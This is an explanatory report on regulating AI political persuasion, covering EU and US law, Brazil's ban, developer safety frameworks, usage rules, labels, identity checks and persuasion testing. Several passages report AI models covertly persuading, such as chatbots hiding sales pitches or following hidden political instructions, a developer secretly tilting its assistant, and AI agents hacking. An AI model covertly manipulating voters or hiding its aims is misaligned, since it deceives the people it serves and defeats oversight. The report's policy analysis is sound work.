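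An AI agent that acts autonomously must also disclose whom it is acting for. The guidelines do not seem to require this of a chatbot that only answers questions. If they don't, the secretly partisan voter guide could comply by disclosing that it is software but not whom it is acting for, which is what voters most need to know.

Under a separate rule, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about politics or other matters of public interest must label it, unless a person with relevant expertise has properly reviewed it. Ropes & Gray add that this reviewer must be identifiable and have the power to change or reject the text, so the operator of a fake profile could not easily use the exception. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks, but providers of systems on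 the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add them, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 shows them how to comply, and harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This description fits public opinion much better than Article 5 does, because it includes beliefs and does not depend on harm to a particular person. However, developers do most of the assessment themselves and propose their own limits for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.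 Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's underlying duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

The most relevant rule is not yet in force. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence how people vote and voters see its output directly. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The amending law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

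### What American courts strike down

A law that allowed chatbots to argue against rent caps but not for them would discriminate by viewpoint. American courts almost always strike down such laws, because they let a government win a debate by silencing the other side.

A law that stopped chatbots from discussing rent caps at all would treat both sides alike, but it would still be based on content, since officials would have to read a conversation to know whether the law applied. Courts subject such laws to strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court used this standard to strike down a town's sign rules, which let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service.

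A few content-based limits on political speech have survived court challenges. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, partly because of the long history of voter intimidation there. A state ban on political persuasion by AI would be much broader, since it would apply in every home in the state. The state would also have to explain why a narrower measure, such as a disclosure rule, would not be enough.

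Rules that apply regardless of content are more likely to survive a legal challenge. Federal law restricts artificial-voice calls made without the recipient's consent, whatever the calls are about. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled on a challenge by political consultants to the rule for mobile phones. It removed an exception for collecting government debts, because the exception favoured one kind of content, and left the rest of the rule in place. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. It later fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million over calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to save their vote for November. The fine was based mainly on the falsified caller ID. A jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges in 2025.

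Banning only false claims would not solve the problem. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions, reasoning that opponents could answer such statements. That law would have applied to the Yes campaign if anyone there had known about the six false claims. States have more freedom to punish lies about when, where and how to vote, because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting and officials can easily establish the right one.

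### Persuasion and coercion by the government

The First Amendment does not stop a government from arguing for its own policies. A city could run a chatbot that defends its rent policy. Officials may also criticise private companies or ask them to change what they publish, but may not use threats to get them to suppress speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but in its letters it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that the commission had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

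*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, claimed that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that, if true, this would violate the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered her authority over the insurer, what she said and how the insurer reacted. An appeals court later held that Vullo was personally immune from the lawsuit, so the NRA could not get damages from her.

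An official who sends an AI developer evidence that its assistant misdescribes a tax is persuading the company. If the same official hints that an investigation will end once the answers improve, that is probably coercion under *Vullo*. Many cases will be harder to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, states and social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether this was coercion, because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials were likely to cause them future harm. Users who suspected that the government had pressured a company to change an assistant's answers would face the same obstacle, without even a deleted post as evidence.

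The federal rules on neutral AI are legally safer because they govern what agencies buy. They would be much harder to defend if an agency used a contract to change what a developer's assistant told the public.

### Deepfakes and disclosure

More than half of American states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. California went further than most. One law prohibited the malicious distribution of deceptive content about candidates for 120 days before an election, and required prominent labels even on parody. Another required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued immediately.

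A federal judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 because it restricted too much speech. He also ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In January 2025, another judge refused to block a similar law in Minnesota but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The law probably didn't apply to Kohls, one of the plaintiffs, because he had labelled his videos as parody, and a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for an emergency order.

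Even if these laws survive, they will not affect most of the persuasion researchers have measured, because they cover fake recordings and images, and the experiments mostly used typed arguments. States may also have to defend their AI laws against the federal government, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules than limits on speech, because disclosure adds information without stopping anyone from speaking. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by companies but upheld, by eight votes to one, the requirement to name who paid for an advertisement. Federal campaign committees must also identify themselves on their websites. No general federal rule requires them to disclose that a chatbot is AI.

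The law limits what a state can make people disclose. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that she had a right to remain anonymous. A rule that makes bots identify themselves as software is easier to defend, because the person behind the bot can stay anonymous. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot on large websites to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote.

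### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

These protections matter less if the First Amendment doesn't cover what an AI system writes. Coverage is easier to argue for a campaign's chatbot, because the campaign chose the message and uses the software to deliver it, as it would use a printing press. It is harder to argue for a general assistant, because nobody may have chosen the position that a particular answer takes.

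Developers can argue that they shape their assistants' answers as an editor shapes a newspaper. The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supports this argument, since it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. But the Court left open how it would treat a feed that only follows users' behaviour. A stronger argument may be that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

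The opposing argument is that speech requires someone who means to say something. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a companion chatbot after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the company's argument so early in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision.

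Governments would still face limits if this argument failed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a city may not discriminate between viewpoints even within a category of speech that it could ban entirely, so a law that barred chatbots from arguing one side of a debate would still risk being struck down.

### Four cases under both systems

The table compares an openly partisan chatbot, a domestic network of fake accounts, the same network under foreign control, and a developer that secretly tilts its own assistant towards one party.

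| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign's disclosed chatbot | Legal with a notice that it is AI, and with a sponsor label if the campaign pays others to build or promote it | Legal and strongly protected, though the campaign may have to identify itself |
| Covert domestic accounts | Illegal if the bots hide that they are AI when they talk to people | Often legal, but California bans bots that hide what they are to influence votes |
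| A foreign operation | As above, and foreign sponsors may not buy advertisements in the three months before a vote | Foreigners may not spend money to influence elections for public office |
| A developer that tilts its assistant | Mostly legal, though large developers must assess the risk of manipulation | Probably protected, unless the developer lies about it or coordinates with a candidate |

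European rules on covert accounts appear strict, but enforcing them depends on finding the operator. The rules still apply to operators who use a downloadable model, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess how people could manipulate their services with fake or automated accounts. American law restricts covert accounts less, even when the operator is known, because it protects anonymous speech and many false statements.

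Foreign operations are easier to ban, because foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights there. But federal law generally prohibits foreign spending only in elections for public office. The Federal Election Commission has not applied the ban to ballot measures, so a foreign campaign for a state rent cap might be legal unless the state had its own ban. Americans also have a right to read foreign propaganda. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld that right by striking down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver such material. The government can therefore punish the sponsor more easily than it can keep the message from willing readers. It also became less able to find sponsors in February 2025, when the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

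The developer that tilts its own assistant is the least regulated of the four. In the EU, its users already know they are talking to AI. Nobody has paid for an advertisement, so the tilt might at most count as in-house political advertising, which only the targeting rules cover. The high-risk category may not help when it takes effect, because it depends on the provider's stated purpose for the system, and few companies would describe a general assistant as a tool for influencing votes. The main remaining safeguard is the duty to assess systemic risks, but the developer would be assessing its own conduct.

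A US law requiring AI assistants to be politically balanced would face an unfavourable precedent. In 1974, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A developer that biased its assistant at a candidate's request might be making an illegal corporate contribution, but it would not be if it acted independently.

Consumer law covers one version of this case in both places. If a company advertised its assistant as neutral and secretly tilted it, regulators could treat the claim as a deceptive statement about a product. A company could avoid that charge by never promising neutrality.

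Biasing a popular AI assistant is the least regulated case. It also has the most potential to change an election result, because the assistant already has an audience. The decision to bias it could come from someone other than its developer. Erikson points out that many popular chatbots belong to American companies, so the US government could use orders or legislation to interfere in other countries' elections through them.

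### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil regulates assistants more directly. In 2024, its electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns, as well as chatbots that impersonate a candidate or another real person. In March 2026, seven months before the general election, it banned chatbots from giving voting advice. The ban applies regardless of intent, payment or harm, so it covers an assistant that favors one side as well as one that gets the parties' positions wrong.

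But the ban also stops chatbots from giving accurate advice to people who ask for it. Erikson considers this too broad, because traditional online voting guides mostly attract people already educated and interested in politics, and chatbots might reach others. The ban may also miss much of the problem, because an assistant that never recommends a candidate can still describe one party's policies more favourably than another's.

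Erikson would instead require companies to adopt policies on voting advice and submit to independent audits. The Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large platforms and search engines. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits of some AI developers. An American audit law would be easier to defend than a ban on advice, though it could still fail if it made companies publish opinions about political content. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

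## What developers and platforms can do to limit it

The law largely lets developers set their own limits on general assistants, so most of those limits are voluntary. Campaign chatbots and fake accounts depend on platforms and phone networks to reach people, so those companies also have some control over them.

### Risk thresholds

Some developers promise to add safeguards to a model, or withhold it, once it reaches a certain level of ability. In 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of such a policy that tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts autonomously, and persuasion. Each had a scale from low to critical. For persuasion, "medium" meant about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, and "critical" meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards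 in place.

The models in the 2026 experiments, including two from OpenAI, were on average more persuasive than champion debaters. They would probably have scored above medium under OpenAI's policy, though a shift of 13 points is far short of being able to convince almost anyone. But OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the policy in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions.

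Experiments show that persuasion can be measured, but it would be hard to count as harm under the definition, however good models became at it, because a manipulated referendum has no death toll and no obvious financial cost. In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion on its list of risks that need more research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its own usage rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

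Regulation has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for fake accounts, since a customer who runs a hundred of them leaves a trail. But monitoring for misuse would probably miss a bias in ChatGPT's own answers, because no customer has broken a rule.

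Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google would release such a model widely only after an internal review judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google recommends fairly modest security against theft of the model, because this kind of harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

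Google DeepMind (2026) presents this threshold alongside its experiments on manipulation, in which nearly half of a policy's opponents changed sides, but the framework does not define how many would be too many. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic gave a third reason for caution in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it considered the capability too poorly understood.

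These policies may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, though in response to hacking by its AI agents, not persuasion.

### Usage rules

When OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold, it kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The company can enforce the ban by closing a customer's account. In January 2024, it suspended the account of the firm behind a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, even though the bot told people it was AI.

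Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The narrower rule is closer to the standard of non-coercion, since it lets a campaign argue openly. It is also harder to enforce, because someone has to judge whether a chatbot is deceptive.

A broad ban mostly affects campaigns that follow the rules. A council candidate who puts her name on a chatbot is easy to find and suspend, but someone running fake accounts can ask for one reply at a time, and each request looks like ordinary writing help. Researchers have also had commercial models argue about politics in tens of thousands of conversations, although some of them may have had the companies' permission.

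Closer monitoring would catch more of this misuse. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. If monitoring for covert campaigning raised costs by the same percentage, a five-cent conversation would cost six cents. The loss of privacy would be a bigger drawback, because the software would have to examine what people say about politics.

### Training the model to behave differently

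OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. An earlier version prohibited "targeted manipulation of political views", according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Targeting is odd to single out, because personal data added less than half a point to persuasion in the largest experiments. A chatbot that gives everyone the same 37 claims is a greater concern.

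OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. The company says its current models do not yet fully live up to these values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Outside tests also found that an older model didn't always follow its developer's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used models to judge whether other models' answers followed the rules their developers had published. With an OpenAI model as the judge, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The low score is more worrying because an OpenAI model might be expected to judge GPT-4.1 leniently.

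Training for accuracy is the easiest change to defend. If a developer halved the usual error rate of 16%, the Yes campaign's chatbot would make three false claims instead of six. Checking claims against the web would make answers slower and more expensive. Accuracy training would help protect voters from false beliefs, but the chatbot would probably remain about as persuasive, since false claims do not seem to be what persuades people.

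Developers could also train models to refuse covert persuasion, such as posing as a neutral voter guide while working for one side. So far, models have often complied with such requests. The e-book chatbot hid its sales pitch when told to, and the assistants tested by Fisher and colleagues followed hidden political instructions. Models may also lack the information they need to decide whether to refuse. The Zurich researchers told their model that Reddit users had consented, and it had no way to check. Models trained to be more suspicious would also refuse novelists, debating coaches and researchers.

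Developers can also have the assistant present opposing arguments. The new Model Spec gives the example of a user who once called herself a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT should report what both supporters and critics think, without quietly slanting the answer towards her party. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. A harder example would be a question where most of the good evidence favours one party.

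Mentioning opposing arguments can make a message more persuasive. A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that mentioned and refuted the other side's arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned those arguments without refuting them were less persuasive. A rule that chatbots must mention both sides could therefore make them more persuasive, unless it also required them to present the other side's case as its supporters would.

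### Shorter and slower answers

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, its persuasive effect fell by about 30%, to the level of coached debaters. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls these limits a mitigation developers and regulators could act on.

The limit would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. It allowed the AI about 51 words every 92 seconds, while the unconstrained AI averaged 294 words per reply. A 294-word explanation of how to vote by post would therefore take six messages and about nine minutes. Few people would accept such delays when asking for a recipe or a computer program.

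A developer could apply the limit only to conversations involving political persuasion, but it would first have to recognise them reliably. Users who asked for the case for a rent cap would also get a worse answer than users who asked how to cook rice. A milder limit would keep answers short by default and let people ask for more. This might keep some of the benefit, because people would choose how much to read, but the experiment did not test it.

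The delay wouldn't reduce the number of people a campaign could reach, because the same software can write to thousands of others while one voter waits 92 seconds.

### Labels

Labelling a chatbot as AI is easy, and European law now requires it, but it seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion. In the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, one version of the chatbot said it was human and another said it was AI. The difference between their effects was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Five weeks later it was 0.018, also indistinguishable from zero.

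The margin of error is about 0.065 points either way. Since the chatbots moved people by 0.363 points, presenting one as AI is unlikely to have reduced its effect by more than 18%. But people may not have believed the chatbot that claimed to be human. If most of them guessed it was AI, the two groups had nearly the same experience.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by AI. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. They also checked whether people believed the labels, and about 95% of those who saw one did. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect. Boissin and colleagues found much the same for conversations about conspiracy theories.

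Labels that reveal the persuader's interests may be slightly more effective. The e-book shop's warning and "Sponsored" labels slightly reduced sales of sponsored books, though the drop could be due to chance. People who were led to see a chatbot as politically biased found it clearly less persuasive. A label that reads "paid for by the Yes campaign" would therefore probably have more effect than one that reads "AI".

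Disclosure still matters for consent, even if it changes nobody's opinion. A surgeon has to tell a patient who will operate, and people don't judge that rule by how many patients refuse. A voter might be happy to hear the case for a rent cap from a neighbour but not want to spend 14 minutes discussing it with a machine. The experiments could not measure this choice well because they paid participants. In real use, a label might limit persuasion by leading some people to close the page. It would also spare people from sympathising with victims who did not exist, as happened on Reddit.

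### Warnings and training for audiences

Warnings are meant to make people more careful before or after they meet a persuasive message, but the trials so far are discouraging. Warnings about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence on people's opinions. In the e-book shop, the warning and labels roughly doubled people's ability to identify which books the chatbot was promoting, but most people still chose a promoted book.

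One problem with training programmes is that they often measure only whether people recognise manipulation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers became about 5 percentage points better at recognising a technique in a test question. The videos are cheap and can reach millions of people, but they teach people to spot techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, whereas AI seems to persuade mostly with long lists of claims.

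Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that several common measures against misinformation also made people more sceptical of true information. A good trial would therefore test a warning with both honest and dishonest chatbots. Suppose each chatbot moves people's opinions by 10 points without a warning. A warning that reduces both effects to 7 has only made people harder to persuade, whereas one that leaves the honest chatbot's effect at 10 and reduces the dishonest one's to 4 has helped them judge what they are told.

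The most useful training might teach people a habit that doesn't depend on spotting tricks, such as asking a second assistant for the best case against what the first one argued. This takes a minute and is free, but it won't help if both assistants have the same bias.

### Identity checks, automated accounts and data

Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive by checking who opens them. A phone number is a weak check. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in December 2025 that a fraudulent phone verification averaged about $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. An operator who wanted 400 accounts would pay $40 for British numbers and nearly $2,000 for Japanese ones. The price seems to depend partly on how hard it is to get a SIM card, so governments can affect it too.

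Checking passports would be a much stronger safeguard against fake accounts, but it would expose dissidents, abuse victims and others with good reason to stay anonymous. A platform could reduce that risk by using an outside service that confirms only that an account belongs to a real person, though people can still rent out their verified accounts. A verification badge that anyone can buy is worse than none, because it makes fake accounts look trustworthy. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X gave out blue "verified" ticks without a meaningful identity check.

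For campaign texts, checking the sender makes more sense than checking the audience. American phone companies already require organisations that send texts in bulk to register. They could add a question about whether software writes the replies, and pass the answer on to voters.

Limiting how often an account can post works against crude spam, but it would not have stopped the Zurich experiment, whose accounts together posted about 1,700 comments in roughly four months, or about 14 a day. Tools that detect AI-written text are also little help, because many real people use AI to polish what they write. Platforms have a better chance if they look for coordination, such as accounts that share a device or repeatedly support each other within minutes. This can also catch genuine activists who organise in a group chat, so people need a way to appeal.

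Outsiders can judge these efforts only if they can see the data. Since October 2025, EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The EU also requires access to public data, and X's fine was partly for obstructing researchers who sought it. With access to removed accounts and records of who saw their posts, researchers could estimate exposure, which a count of fake accounts doesn't measure. Providing this access takes staff time and puts users' privacy at risk. Private conversations with an assistant are more sensitive than posts, so the developer would need to run the analysis for researchers or remove anything that identified the user.

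### Models that anyone can retrain

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and change it. People who download it can remove refusals, labels and length limits, and ignore the usage rules without anyone noticing. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

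People can also make such a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a small Llama model by training a second model to choose its replies. That training required a large experiment, but a campaign could reuse a published version of the second model at almost no cost.

Before releasing a model's weights, developers could retrain the model for persuasion themselves to measure how persuasive others could make it. OpenAI's framework recommends this kind of test before the company releases a model's weights, but only for the risks the framework tracks, which no longer include persuasion.

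Open models can also lead to weaker safeguards on closed ones. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can already do. If an equally manipulative model is available with few safeguards, Google's own model adds little risk, so Google might release it with weaker safeguards than it otherwise would. This reasoning is sound for each release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

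Measures taken by developers do little against a determined campaign or a foreign government, which can use a downloaded model. Anyone using a downloaded model still has to find an audience, so measures that limit reach, such as platform checks and rules on advertising, are more useful against them. Developers' measures matter much more for popular general assistants, which already have an audience and remain under their developers' control.

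Banning open weights would also hinder research on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate the effects of model size and training only because they could retrain open models themselves.

### What independent tests should report

Developers currently choose whether and how to test persuasion, and what to publish. Hackenburg, who leads research on persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that influence on people should become a standard part of evaluating AI. The institute is a government body that could run such tests. The table lists what a regular report would need to contain.

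| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Effect when told to persuade | A randomised experiment with a control group and the same human benchmark each time |
| Effect in ordinary use | The same experiment, with people asking their own questions and no instruction to persuade |
| Balance between sides | Separate effects for each side on the same undecided people |
| Accuracy | The share of false claims, and what people wrongly believe a week later |
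| Persistence | Further surveys after one month and six |
| Willingness to deceive | How often the model agrees to hide its aim or identity |
| Effect after retraining | For open-weight models, the effect after a serious attempt to make them more persuasive |

Developers would have to run these tests on updates as well as launches. GPT-4o, for example, became 3.5 points more persuasive between two versions with the same product name. Google reassesses a new version only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. Google decides that partly with general tests, which could easily miss a change in persuasiveness.

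These tests cost little by the industry's standards. Comparing a new version with the old one to within 2 points takes about 3,140 people, or around £12,600 at £4 per person. Testing the balance between two sides takes about 12,500 people and £50,000. The testers should publish every result, including those that show no difference, and say who paid for the work and whether the developer could delay publication.

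They should also state in advance which results would require a response. For example, a developer might have to investigate any gap of more than 2 points between the two sides and publish an explanation within a month. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, a company can decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.

Finally, the report would need figures that only the developer has: how many people ask the assistant about an election, in which countries, and how long they talk. An assistant with a 2-point lean and ten million political users matters more than one with a 10-point lean and ten thousand users.
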